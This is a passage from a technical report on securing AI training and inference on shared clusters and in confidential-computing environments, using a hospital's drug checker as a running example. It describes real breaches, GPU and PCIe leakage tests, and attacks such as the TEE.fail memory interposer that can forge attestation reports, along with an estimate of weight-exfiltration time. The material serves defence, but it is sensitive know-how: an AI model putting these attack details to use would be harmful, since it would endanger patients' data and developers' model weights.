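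The operating system helps set up an RDMA connection but does not handle the data sent over it, so its firewall cannot block the data and its monitoring tools cannot inspect them. The network cards and switches have to keep tenants apart instead. Guo and colleagues add that some of this equipment has not been thoroughly tested for security, and that its speed and complexity make suspicious activity hard to spot.

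Scanning for malware is also difficult at this scale. A cluster can store a petabyte (a million gigabytes) or more, while most scanning tools are designed for a single machine. Scanning everything takes a long time and slows jobs reading the same disks. The guide suggests scanning files when users write them, and again in batches later.

### The four zones of SP 800-223

The guide divides a cluster into four zones, and the hospital's job passes through all of them.

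| Zone | What it contains | Threats in the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Login nodes, data transfer nodes, web portals | Password guessing, hijacked sessions, denial of service, malicious downloads, users who overload shared nodes |
| Management | Scheduler, configuration systems, logs | Takeover of privileged software, users who try to log in without permission, cloud flaws if the zone runs in a cloud |
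| Computing | Compute nodes, GPUs, fast interconnect | Leaks between tenants, side channels, container escapes, faulty user software, misuse of computing time |
| Data storage | Parallel file system, archives | Deleted, corrupted or false data, careless handling by authorised users, revealing file names, disk failure |

Attackers can alter data in the storage zone as well as steal it. Someone who altered the hospital's archive could train the drug checker to miss a dangerous combination. File names can also reveal private information even when the contents are secure, for example if the hospital names each file after a patient.

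Only the access zone connects directly to outside networks. Guo and colleagues recommend separate physical networks for administration, high-speed computing and users, and that ordinary users should have no direct access to the management zone. These measures make it harder for someone with a stolen user password to reach the scheduler's server. They are less effective against someone who has gained administrator rights on a compute node, because the node needs access to the shared file system to do its work.

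Encrypting each user's files with a separate key would limit that damage. The guide says that even a system administrator could not then read them. This is true of stored files, but an administrator could still read the decrypted records in a node's memory while the job runs.

### Intrusions in 2020 and 2026

In May 2020, several European supercomputing centres took machines offline or cut off outside access after discovering intruders. They included centres in Germany and Switzerland and the one in Edinburgh that ran ARCHER, then Britain's national supercomputer. The security team of EGI, a federation of European computing centres, reported that the attackers were using stolen SSH credentials to move between centres and were using machines to mine cryptocurrency.

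The attackers benefited from the way researchers work together. A scientist may have accounts at several centres and use SSH keys to log in without typing a password. Anyone who copies such a key can log in as the scientist until the centre revokes it.

Centres have since had more reason to demand a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Guo and colleagues call this a proven way to reduce unauthorised access. Some owners of sensitive data have also tightened their conditions. CASC (2025), a coalition of American academic computing centres, says centres must now meet NIST SP 800-171 if they handle controlled genomic data, such as the records in the US database dbGaP. This security standard covers sensitive but unclassified information.

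Stolen credentials remain a problem. In November 2026, the Japanese research institute RIKEN disclosed a breach of Fugaku, once the world's fastest supercomputer. *Japan's most powerful supercomputer may have been hacked* (Haslam, 2026) reports that investigators were looking into unauthorised software on the system. *Hackers infiltrate Japan's former world-leading Fugaku supercomputer* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the hackers planted malware and stole credentials for more than 4,500 users, and that the attack forced the machine offline.

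RIKEN found signs that the intruders had also reached the addresses, phone numbers and identity checks of 4,222 users (日本時事新聞, *富岳不正アクセス、住所や電話番号も漏えい前提に 理研が第2報、外部接続の鍵430件*, 2026). The breach involved 430 keys for connecting to outside systems. Any key that still worked could have let the intruders move on to another centre, as attackers did in 2020.

Ageing equipment can also leave a cluster vulnerable. South Africa's Lengau supercomputer was breached in May 2026, and the science minister blamed vulnerabilities in the ageing system. Mzekandaba (2026), in *Cause of breach on SA’s supercomputer revealed*, adds that the original vendors no longer fully support some of its components. A publicly funded centre may have to wait for its next grant to replace such equipment, whereas a commercial cloud company can spread the cost over many customers.

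*China's supercomputing centre may have suffered major data breach* (Goel, 2026) relays an unconfirmed CNN report of the largest reported theft, in which a hacker took more than 10 petabytes from the National Supercomputing Centre in Tianjin. The hacker allegedly entered through a compromised virtual private network and copied data for about six months over several channels at once. If the report is accurate, nobody noticed the theft among the centre's normal traffic, which is plausible because thousands of users routinely move very large files there.

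### How SP 800-234 adapts ordinary security rules

In May 2026, NIST published a second guide for clusters, SP 800-234 (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026). It builds on the moderate baseline, a standard set of security measures, called controls, for US government systems where a breach would cause serious harm, and adapts 60 of these controls to clusters. The public draft, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), had 288 controls in all, so most of the ordinary rules apply unchanged. One of the 288, a limit on how many sessions a user may have open at once, is not in the moderate baseline.

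The general version of control SC-4, reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-4*, tells operators to prevent "unauthorized and unintended information transfer" through resources that several users share. For compute nodes, the draft requires operators to clear GPUs and other accelerators before the next user gets them. SP 800-223 suggests measures such as resetting the GPU, restarting the node and checking its firmware. The node can't run paid jobs during any of these steps, so centres have a reason to do as little as possible. The hospital should ask which steps the centre takes after every job, and whether they include clearing the local disk.

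The SC-8 control covers data in transit. The draft keeps the usual requirement to encrypt connections that enter the cluster from outside, including those from the centre's own office network. Inside the cluster, it allows a private network that outsiders cannot reach as a substitute, because encryption there may not be practical yet. Patient records could therefore travel between nodes in readable form. The private network keeps outsiders from intercepting them but would not stop a technician from reading them by tapping a cable.

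SI-3 is the control for malicious software. An ordinary office can scan every disk regularly, but the draft says this is often infeasible for a large file system. Centres may relax the control where it harms performance, and the draft's preferred method is to scan programs as they run. It also relies on users' computers to check files before upload. That is sensible against accidental infections, but an intruder with a stolen key can upload files from a computer that nobody has checked.

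Under RA-5, a related control on vulnerability scanning, scanning one node may be enough because clusters contain many identical nodes. If the nodes have no disks and all load the same system image, the centre can scan the image once. This shortcut reduces security only slightly, because a flaw in the image would be on every node anyway.

IA-11 requires users to prove their identity again from time to time. Nobody is there to answer the prompt when a training job runs overnight, and according to the draft, centres often set the interval to infinity. Users should still provide a second proof of identity when they enter the cluster, but may then move between nodes without repeating it. Administrators in the management zone have to confirm their identity as usual. The draft suggests a locked screen to offset the risk of long sessions. This would stop a passer-by from using an unattended computer,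 but not an intruder who had taken over the session remotely.

These adjustments make the rules realistic but give centres a lot of discretion. Two centres could both follow SP 800-234 while one restarts every node between jobs and the other only resets the GPUs. According to the draft, a cluster with several tenants, as in the hospital's case, may also need additional rules of its own.

### Separating tenants on Isambard-AI

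For stronger separation, Watson, Kawafi and colleagues set aside some nodes of the Isambard-AI supercomputer and ran them with Kubernetes, which cloud companies use to manage containers across many machines (*Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services*, 2026). Slurm still runs the largest jobs on the rest of the supercomputer.

The main obstacle was Slingshot, the network that connects the nodes. In *Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap*, Friese, Eleliemy and colleagues (2025) concluded that its standard software was unsuitable for secure use by several tenants. Kubernetes can restrict ordinary network traffic but not remote direct memory access (RDMA). Containers on the same node also shared access to the network card, which could not tell them apart.

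Friese and colleagues' solution, which the Bristol team adopted, gives each job a number called a virtual network identifier (VNI). When a container starts, the system creates an entry on the node that lets the container use this number. The container must match the entry before it can open an RDMA connection. The network card then labels every outgoing packet with the number, the switches forward the packet only to members of the same virtual network, and the receiving card checks the label again.

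Slingshot's original software could tie such an entry only to a user or group, but a container may be able to change its own user and group numbers. The new version ties the entry to the container's network namespace, whose identity the container cannot change. A network namespace is a separate view of the network that the host's kernel creates for each container.

The Bristol team tested this by giving two communicating containers different VNIs, and they lost contact as intended. The researchers then gave a third container the identifiers of one of the other two, but it could not listen in because it was in the wrong namespace. They describe the test as preliminary. A determined attacker would try much more, including exploiting flaws in the driver and the kernel that the containers still share.

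The VNI isolation had almost no effect on speed. Small messages between Kubernetes containers on different nodes took about 3.11 microseconds with or without it. Without Kubernetes they took about 2.22 microseconds, so Kubernetes added roughly 40%. Large messages reached the network's full speed of 200 gigabits per second in every case. Training mostly sends large messages, so the extra delay on small ones would probably matter little to the hospital's job.

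#### A trusted research environment for medical data

A trusted research environment (TRE) lets approved researchers analyse sensitive data while its operators control and record what enters and leaves. The Bristol team installed FRIDGE, a TRE designed by a group of British institutions. It lets an organisation that already has a TRE borrow a supercomputer's GPUs without giving up control over its data and users.

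If the hospital had such a TRE, an approved researcher would submit the training job there. The request would go to a small access cluster in Bristol, and a proxy would forward it to an isolated cluster with no direct connection to the public internet. That cluster would run the job from a stored container image, keep the data on encrypted disks and return the results to the hospital's TRE. Network rules would stop other tenants' containers from contacting the job's container.

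FRIDGE relies on containers, network rules and encrypted disks and does not include a TEE, so an administrator who controls the host's kernel could still read the records in memory. Watson and colleagues go too far when they describe this enclave as opaque to the host system. FRIDGE would protect the hospital much better against other users than against the staff in Bristol.

The researchers also point out a serious weakness in their installation. Jobs that use Slingshot need broad privileges on the host to reach its network libraries. These privileges give attackers more ways to break out of a container and undermine the isolation that the project was meant to provide.

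Several hospitals could also use federated learning to train a model together without pooling their records. Each site trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the model changes to a central server, which combines them and returns a new version. Wright and colleagues trained a small image-recognition model this way on Isambard-AI and two other British supercomputers. The two machines with GPUs finished each round in seconds, then sat idle for about nine minutes until the third, which used only ordinary processors, finished.

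The central server never receives the records, but the changes it does receive can still reveal something about them. The method is less attractive to the developer in the example because every site receives a full copy of the weights.

#### The model-hosting service

The second service keeps a language model running so that several researchers can use it without each loading a copy. Some of the demand came from users at the UK AI Security Institute, who want to run models in isolation and get reproducible results. The team tested the service with the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, split over eight GPUs on two nodes.

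With VNI isolation off, a single user waited an average of 120 milliseconds for the first token and then received about 22 tokens per second. In a heavier test with isolation on and 20 requests per second, the service took less than half as long per token as the setup in the Bristol centre's own instructions and produced about three times as many tokens per second. Watson and colleagues say they had optimised the service by accident. The new setup also did well with isolation off, so isolation doesn't explain the improvement. The result shows that separating tenants doesn't have to make a large model slow.

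The design needs much more work before other centres can copy it. Each network card supports only three isolated containers, because each container uses a scarce hardware resource. The system also ran low on VNIs because finished jobs kept theirs until someone deleted the jobs' records. The team had to set an automatic expiry. One component, originally written for agricultural sensors, had received no updates for more than a year and probably has no maintainer. Storage for the research environment grows only when the centre adds nodes. In November 2026, Wright and colleagues still described the Kubernetes service as under development.

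### A company's own training cluster

An AI developer that trains models on its own cluster has no outside tenants who could look for leftover data in its GPUs or open RDMA connections to its jobs, so it doesn't need Multi-Instance GPU or VNIs to keep such tenants apart. It can also require every user to follow the same rules, which a university centre with thousands of visiting researchers cannot easily do.

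Insiders are still a risk, because researchers need to load the weights to do their work and administrators can reach every node. Guo and colleagues distinguish insiders who cause harm by accident from those who do so deliberately, for example by uploading malicious code. An intruder who steals an employee's credentials gains the same access as the employee. Separating users from one another limits how much an insider or intruder can take with one account.

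A thief also has more to gain from an AI developer's cluster than from an academic one. The valuable data on an academic machine belong to many projects, whereas a developer's cluster may hold its most advanced model, with a copy of the weights in every checkpoint. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 GB. If the hacker in Tianjin really copied 10 petabytes in six months, copying those weights at the same average rate would take about 20 minutes.

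A developer can make model weights harder to steal by limiting who may read whole checkpoints, watching for unusually large transfers and slowing outgoing connections. The draft of SP 800-234 recommends that administrators have separate accounts for their ordinary work, and that centres keep their most detailed logs in the management zone, where an intruder could do the most damage. TEEs could also keep administrators from reading a training job's memory, although protecting a job that spans many servers is harder than protecting one machine.

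A single-tenant cluster can be worse for the hospital than a shared one. If the developer adapts the model on its own machines, it keeps control of the weights, but the hospital loses control of its patient records. Because the developer would both own the model and operate the machines, every insider who could steal the weights could also read the records.

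## How a trusted execution environment protects a CPU and a GPU

On the platforms and clusters described so far, an administrator who controls the host's kernel can read patient records while the model processes them. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent this. Suppose the operator runs the hospital's drug checker in a confidential virtual machine, on a server with AMD processors and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Several things must happen before the first record arrives. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and measures its software. The GPU starts in confidential mode and agrees on encryption keys with the virtual machine. A verifier then checks both chips. The developer's key service releases the key for decrypting the model's weights only if both chips pass.

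### Starting the confidential virtual machine

The operator's hypervisor still creates the virtual machine and decides when it runs, so the processor has to protect the virtual machine from the hypervisor. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) how AMD does this. They work for Confidential AI, which sells confidential computing.

AMD puts a small separate processor, the AMD Secure Processor, on the same chip as the main cores. It starts before them and runs its own firmware. For each virtual machine, it generates a random key and loads it into the memory controller, the part of the chip that moves data to and from the server's memory. The hypervisor cannot read this key. The controller encrypts whatever the virtual machine writes to its private memory and decrypts it when the machine reads it back. Data such as a patient's record is therefore readable inside the processor,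 including its caches, but an administrator who copies that memory gets only ciphertext.

Whenever a virtual machine pauses, the processor saves the contents of its registers, the small stores that hold the values it is working on. In the first version of AMD's technology, the hypervisor could read these saved values, which might include part of a record or a key. The second version encrypted them too.

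The third version, SEV-SNP, also protects data from tampering. Suppose the drug checker adds a penicillin allergy to a patient's list in memory. Without this protection, a hostile hypervisor could copy the encrypted page before the change and put the old copy back afterwards. The processor would decrypt it correctly, but the allergy would be missing.

SEV-SNP prevents this with a reverse map table, which has a 16-byte entry for each 4,096-byte page of memory and so takes up about 0.4% of the memory it covers. Each entry records which virtual machine owns the page, the address at which the page should appear and whether the virtual machine has accepted it. To write to the page, the hypervisor must first reassign it, and the hardware then marks the page as not accepted. When the virtual machine next tries to read the page, it gets an error. The software in the virtual machine should then shut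 down, because accepting the page again would let the attack succeed.

### Measuring the software

While the virtual machine loads, the Secure Processor computes a fingerprint of it page by page, using a standard hash function called SHA-384:

new fingerprint = SHA-384(old fingerprint, SHA-384(page contents), address, page type, permissions)

Each step includes the previous result, so changing one byte, moving a page or loading the pages in a different order changes the final value.

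In a typical setup, the fingerprint covers the virtual machine's firmware, kernel, kernel settings, a small set of start-up files and the processor's initial state. It doesn't cover anything the virtual machine loads later from a disk or the network. If the drug checker is on a disk, the measured start-up software must check the disk against a known hash. Otherwise the operator could replace the drug checker without changing the fingerprint.

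The hospital or the developer can also sign the expected fingerprint in advance and give it to the operator. The Secure Processor then refuses to start a virtual machine that doesn't match the fingerprint. Without this option, a modified virtual machine can run until someone checks its report, although it would not yet have any records or weights to steal.

### Starting the GPU and agreeing on keys

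NVIDIA publishes few details of how its confidential mode works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed much of it in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by altering NVIDIA's open-source drivers to record their messages to an H100 and comparing the results with the company's patents. They found that several components inside the GPU each handle part of the security work.

| Component | Main job in confidential mode |
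|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Checks the first firmware the GPU loads |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Manages the GPU and agrees on keys with the virtual machine |
| Secure Processor (SEC2) | Sets up protected memory, produces the attestation report and erases memory |
| Copy engines | Encrypt and decrypt data that enters or leaves the GPU |

The GPU starts its firmware in stages. The FSP first runs code that nobody can change after manufacture, and this code checks the signature on the FSP's firmware. The FSP then checks the first code for the GSP, and that code checks the rest of the GSP's firmware before running it. An operator therefore can't install firmware that NVIDIA hasn't signed. However, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) notes that a valid signature doesn't rule out bugs or an outdated version. Attestation later checks for outdated or revoked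 versions.

Next, the GPU driver inside the virtual machine opens a connection to the GSP using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating devices and setting up encrypted connections to them. The two use a Diffie-Hellman exchange to agree on a secret over a link that the operator can watch. In the textbook version, both sides know a number *g* and a large prime *p*. The driver picks a secret number *a* and sends *g*^*a* mod *p*, and the GPU picks a secret number *b* and sends *g*^*b* mod *p*. Each side can compute *g*^(*ab*) mod *p*, but an eavesdropper who sees only the two messages cannot feasibly do so.

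The driver and the GPU derive 44 keys from the shared secret. The GSP and SEC2 use six each. The H100's eight copy engines use the other 32. Each engine has four, with separate keys for each direction of transfer and for the kernel and ordinary programs.

### Checking the processor and the GPU

The hospital can now ask for proof of what is running. Its computer sends a fresh random number to the virtual machine, which combines it with the public key for its encrypted network connection and hashes the result. The Secure Processor puts this hash in a 64-byte field of the attestation report, adds the software's fingerprint and signs the report. According to Asad and colleagues, the hospital's computer should then check the following:

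1. **The certificates.** A certificate is a signed statement about who owns a key. AMD's root key vouches for an intermediate key, which vouches for the key that signed the report. That last key is unique to one chip and one firmware version. The hospital should keep its own copy of AMD's root certificate, because an attacker on the network could supply a fake one.
2. **Revocation.** AMD publishes a list of certificates that it has withdrawn, for example because a key has leaked.
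3. **The signature.** A valid signature shows that the report came from a genuine AMD chip, provided that nobody has stolen the key, as researchers have managed to do on early SEV-SNP chips.
4. **The contents.** The fingerprint must match the reference value, the firmware must be recent enough, and the debugging mode must be off. The 64-byte field must match the random number and the connection's public key.

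The random number stops the operator from reusing an old report. The public key ties the report to the connection, so the operator cannot show the hospital a genuine report from one machine while sending the records to another.

The reference value comes from a repeatable build of the software, because even a timestamp inserted by the compiler would make a server running the correct software fail the check.

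The GPU needs its own check, which a program inside the virtual machine can run. The program collects a chain of five certificates that ends at NVIDIA's root, replaces that root with a trusted local copy, and asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked. It then requests a signed report from the GPU with 64 measurements of firmware and settings, and compares these with signed reference values downloaded from NVIDIA. A mismatch means the GPU isn't in the expected state. The hospital can also inspect the GPU's report itself, or rely on the program if the fingerprint covers the program's code.

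Accounts differ slightly on the order of these steps. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a GPU that releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds. In NVIDIA's white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (2025), Nertney and Mandakolathur put the key exchange first, but the GPU can't run any programs until attestation succeeds. In both accounts, the GPU can't process the hospital's records before it passes attestation.

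The driver normally blocks work until someone marks the GPU as ready, but a GPU in developer mode starts with the mark already set (NVIDIA, 2025). This mode gives programmers access to performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing. Attestation fails when a GPU is in developer mode, so the risk is to customers who skip attestation.

### Releasing the key to the weights

The developer doesn't want the operator to have a readable copy of the weights at any point, including while the file is in storage. A key broker, a service that hands out decryption keys under set conditions, makes this possible. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes one such broker, which the company built for its own product. In the hospital example, it would work as follows:

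1. The developer encrypts the weights and gives the encrypted file to the operator to store.
2. The developer gives the key to the broker, which runs in its own confidential virtual machine, along with a policy that states which software may receive it.
3. The virtual machine running the drug checker loads the encrypted file and sends the broker its attestation report.
4. The broker checks the report against the policy and releases the key.
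5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory.

The operator handles both the file and the machine but never has the key. An administrator who started a different program to copy the weights would get the encrypted file but not the key. The same arrangement would protect the weights if the developer installed the model on the hospital's own servers.

Containers created a problem for Confidential AI because an attestation report covers what a virtual machine loads at launch, and one virtual machine may later start many containers. They would all present the same report, so a harmless-looking container could request a key meant for another. The company therefore had to give each container an identity that the broker could check. The broker also withholds the key if someone starts the right program with different settings, which might, for example, turn on detailed logs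 containing patients' prompts.

The broker protects the developer, so the hospital uses its own check to protect the records. If the developer updates the server software, the fingerprint changes. The broker's policy must then allow the new version, and the hospital should approve it separately before sending more records.

### Crossing the link to the GPU

The weights are now readable inside the virtual machine's protected memory, but the GPU cannot fetch them because the processor stops attached devices from reading private memory. Otherwise, a hostile device could copy its contents. The data must also cross the PCIe link between the processor and the GPU, where someone could attach equipment to record it.

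NVIDIA's solution is a staging buffer (or bounce buffer), an area of ordinary memory that the virtual machine, the GPU and the host can all read. To send a patient's record, software in the virtual machine encrypts it in private memory and copies the ciphertext to the buffer. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the ciphertext, decrypts it and puts the record in the GPU's protected memory. The model's answer returns the same way. The extra copying and encryption slows the system somewhat.

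The encryption method, AES-GCM, also detects changes. The sender attaches a short code computed from the ciphertext and the key, and the receiver computes it again. If an administrator has altered even one bit of the message, the codes differ and decryption fails. Both sides also count their messages and use the count in the encryption, so decryption fails if someone records a message and resends it later. The two sides must never reuse a count with the same key, because that weakens the encryption. NVIDIA's software can replace keys to avoid this, but the August 2025 release could not do so on Blackwell, the generation after the H100's Hopper.

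Newer hardware may not need the staging buffer. Under a set of standards called trusted I/O, the processor lets an approved GPU access the virtual machine's private memory, and the hardware encrypts the PCIe link. The processor, the GPU and the software must all support this. Nertney and Mandakolathur present it as an option for Blackwell, but Gu and colleagues found from the notes for a later driver that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs still used staging buffers. Linux gained its first support for the necessary link encryption in February 2026.

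### Why GPU memory holds readable data

The weights and the records sit unencrypted in an H100's memory, inside a protected region that can take up about 90% of that memory. A firewall blocks the host from accessing this region. While the GPU's computing units are using the region, they cannot write to memory outside it, which limits the damage from a faulty program copying records to somewhere the operator can read them. Before the GPU becomes available to the host again, SEC2 deletes the session keys and erases the memory.

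There are two explanations for leaving the H100's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) unencrypted. The memory is inside the same sealed package as the GPU, and according to the team's 2025 paper, NVIDIA doesn't try to defend against someone who opens the package and probes the connections. An ordinary server's memory is on removable modules, which are much easier to reach. *CloakLM* (2026) adds that encryption would slow the GPU too much, because a language model reads its weights from memory again for every step of its answer.

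Sources disagree about whether Blackwell data-centre GPUs encrypt their HBM. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that one of them, the B100, does, but no cloud company offered the chip in confidential mode at the time, so the researchers could not test it. *CloakLM* describes the HBM of both Hopper and Blackwell as unencrypted. NVIDIA's release notes mention encrypted memory traffic for only one GPU, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell. Encryption makes more sense for that card because its memory chips are outside the GPU's package.

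| GPU | Is its memory encrypted in confidential mode? |
|---|---|
| H100 (Hopper) | No |
| B100 and B200 (Blackwell, with HBM) | Probably not, though sources conflict |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | Yes |
| Rubin, the generation after Blackwell | Unclear |

The omission from NVIDIA's notes is only weak evidence about the B100 and B200, but it agrees with *CloakLM*, and no test supports the opposing claim. For Rubin, NVIDIA promises in *Confidential AI Solutions* to protect the GPU's memory but doesn't specify how. The hospital should assume that its records are readable inside the package of any GPU with HBM unless NVIDIA states otherwise.

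When a model is too large for one GPU, the GPUs running it exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. Eight Hopper GPUs can join one confidential virtual machine, but the NVLink traffic between them is unencrypted, while the newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt theirs.

### What independent tests of the H100 found

Gu and colleagues tested how well the H100's protections work in practice. They passed one GPU through to a confidential virtual machine on a server with AMD SEV-SNP and acted as a hostile operator.

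Their first test examined the GPU's control registers, which the host normally uses to manage the GPU. In confidential mode, the firewall is supposed to hide most of them. The researchers wrote a program that read the entire 16 MB register area four bytes at a time, which took 4,194,304 reads. They ran it with confidential mode off and then on.

| Value returned | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
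|---|---|---|
| Non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 positions) |
| Zero | The remainder | 99.78% |
| Error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The firewall hides most of the registers, since about 333,000 positions returned a value without it. The 1,042 still readable may be harmless, because the operator still needs to manage the GPU, for instance by checking its health. But NVIDIA doesn't document what they do, so the researchers could not tell whether any reveals something sensitive. The researchers only read from the registers, so the test doesn't show what an attacker could achieve by writing to them.

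In the second set of tests, the team traced data across the PCIe link. They identified six paths and, where possible, examined what each one left in memory that the host can read.

| Data path | What is protected | What is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Contents encrypted | Queue headers and markers that show which command is next |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Contents encrypted | Timing that can reveal the size of a transfer |
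| Reports of memory errors | Contents encrypted | A marker that changes when an error occurs |
| Memory shared by processor and GPU | Most commands encrypted | Queue data and completion signals in the set-up channel |
| Commands to erase GPU memory | Commands signed, so changes are detectable | The commands themselves and their completion signals |
| Programs, weights and user data | Unknown | Unknown |

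The first path shows how an attacker might use such leftovers. The team matched the recorded commands against a list of 1,588 command types, then inspected the shared memory from the host. The commands' contents were encrypted, but a table of their locations was readable. The table's first entry is its own address, so an attacker can search memory for a page that begins with its own address, then follow the table to the queue. Changing the queue's markers could make the GPU skip commands, repeat them or run them out of order.

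On the second path, the researchers timed 4,394 transfers. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less, so an observer could tell large transfers from small ones. In the hospital's case, the operator could learn something about when the drug checker is busy and how much data it moves. The researchers did not recover a patient's record or a model's weights in any of the tests. They reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the exposed command data and disguising the timing.

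The sixth path matters most to the hospital and the developer because it carries the weights, the records and the programs that run on the GPU. CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, manages this path, and the researchers could not check it because the important parts of CUDA are closed source. They saw CUDA fetch the expected keys and call a standard encryption library, but could not follow the data any further. From this they infer that the weights and records are encrypted on this path. The inference is reasonable, but customers still have to trust NVIDIA that their most sensitive data is encrypted.

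Because the firmware is closed, the researchers also could not determine whether the FSP or SEC2 switches on confidential mode and produces the attestation report, and NVIDIA's public descriptions conflict on this point. They could not see how the GSP starts SEC2 or learn why SEC2 can decrypt data but not encrypt it, a limitation that leaves its completion signals exposed. Their server didn't support confidential mode across several GPUs at the time, so the results don't cover large models that need more than one GPU.

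### Intel SGX, Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP

The hospital could also use Intel processors. Intel's older technology, SGX, isolates part of a single program in an enclave that the operating system cannot read. Intel's newer technology, TDX, isolates a whole virtual machine, as SEV-SNP does.

| | Intel SGX | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it isolates | Part of one program | A whole virtual machine | A whole virtual machine |
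| Customer's software that must work correctly | The code in the enclave | The virtual machine's kernel and the programs in it | The virtual machine's kernel and the programs in it |
| Chip maker's software that must work correctly | Processor firmware and Intel's signing enclave | Processor firmware, the TDX module and Intel's signing enclave | Secure Processor firmware and processor firmware |
| Works with NVIDIA's confidential mode | No | Yes | Yes |

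SGX requires trusting the least software. An enclave might contain a few thousand lines of code, whereas a virtual machine includes a Linux kernel with millions. But programmers have to divide their software into trusted and untrusted parts, or add a layer that lets an unmodified program run in an enclave. Early versions also had only 128 MB of protected memory, far too little for a model whose weights take up 16 GB. SGX remains useful for small tasks such as protecting keys, and TDX uses an SGX enclave to sign its attestation reports.

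TDX and SEV-SNP let the hospital run ordinary software without rewriting it, but a flaw in the virtual machine's kernel can expose everything inside. AMD's SEV-SNP partly addresses this by providing four privilege levels within a virtual machine. A small security module can run at the highest level and keep its keys from the kernel, which runs at a lower level. An intruder who took over the kernel could still read the patient records it handles.

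The choice between TDX and SEV-SNP matters less. TDX places an Intel-signed program, the TDX module, between the hypervisor and the virtual machine, while AMD gives much of the same work to its Secure Processor. Asad and colleagues think such designs differ mostly in naming and firmware details. NVIDIA's confidential mode requires one of the two, so SGX alone cannot protect a model running on the H100.

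### What the design never promised

NVIDIA's threat model, the list of attacks the company tries to stop, includes software attacks, basic physical attacks, attacks on the encryption, and attempts to restore old software or resend old data. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that it excludes denial of service and sophisticated physical attacks.

A trusted execution environment can't stop an operator from switching off the drug checker. The records stay secret, because the keys that protect them in memory disappear when the virtual machine or the GPU shuts down. But the checker can no longer warn doctors about dangerous drug combinations, so the hospital needs a second provider or pharmacists who can check prescriptions by hand.

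A TEE also doesn't make the code inside it safe. If an intruder exploits a bug an hour after attestation, the attestation report won't show it. AMD doesn't claim to protect against most side channels. The hypervisor can still observe when the virtual machine runs and which pages of memory it uses, even though it can't read them. NVIDIA turns off the GPU's performance counters in full confidential mode to remove one such source of information.

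Physical attacks are harder to judge because the two chip makers' promises don't quite match. NVIDIA aims to prevent data theft through devices attached to the PCIe link or the server's memory. However, Asad and colleagues say SEV-SNP is not designed to resist devices attached to the memory, and they cite researchers who have carried out such attacks. The H100 relies on the AMD processor to protect the virtual machine, so the hospital should plan around AMD's narrower promise. In most clouds, the company that runs the hypervisor also owns the building, so even if the hospital stops trusting that company's software, it still has to trust the company's technicians not to attach equipment to a running server.

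## How trusted execution environments have been broken

Researchers have attached equipment to running servers and stolen the keys that attestation depends on. Other attacks need only the operator's usual control over the host's software. A TEE is meant to withstand that control, so these attacks are a more direct failure, but chip makers can often fix the flaws they exploit with new firmware. The flaws behind the physical attacks are built into the chips' memory encryption, and Intel and AMD don't consider themselves responsible for fixing them.

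### Reading encrypted memory with TEE.fail

The best-known physical attack, published by Chuang, Seto and colleagues in October 2025, uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot so that other equipment can record the traffic. Earlier research had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. Their paper, *TEE.fail*, describes one built from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. The attack also requires control of the host's operating system, which an operator already has.

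The interposer records only ciphertext, so the attack depends on a weakness in how server processors encrypt memory. The encryption is deterministic, which means that the result depends on nothing but the key, the address and the data:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the same ciphertext appears twice. Suppose the drug checker uses one block of memory to record whether the current patient is pregnant. An observer who sees ciphertext A, then B, then A again knows that the first and third patients have the same status. If the observer also knows whether one of those patients is pregnant, they can tell whether each later patient is too. Longer and more varied data, such as a doctor's notes, rarely repeats exactly, so it is much harder to recover this way.

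Cryptographic keys are vulnerable because programs process them in small pieces. To sign a message, the program the researchers attacked first writes a table of numbers to memory, then looks up entries in an order that depends on a secret. The researchers recorded each entry's ciphertext as the program wrote it and recognised it when the program read it back, which revealed the secret. They needed to observe only one signature to recover an Intel attestation key.

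AMD's newest processors, the Zen 5 generation, have Ciphertext Hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory. It doesn't protect against an interposer, which reads the ciphertext directly from the memory connection. Chuang and colleagues used their interposer to extract signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on a Zen 5 processor.

### Why one stolen key matters on other machines

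Each Intel server processor has its own certification key, which both SGX and TDX rely on. Intel certifies this key, which is then used to certify the key that signs attestation reports. Chuang and colleagues stole a certification key from a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. They could then certify a signing key of their own and sign any report they liked on any computer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at a blockchain company that uses TEEs, adds that one forged TDX report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level.

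Someone with such a key could defeat every check that the hospital makes on the processor. The attacker would copy the expected fingerprint into a report, add the hospital's fresh random number and the public key of an ordinary computer, and sign the report. The certificates, signature and contents would all look correct, so the hospital would send its records to an unprotected machine. A key broker that relied on the same checks would give that machine the key to the developer's weights.

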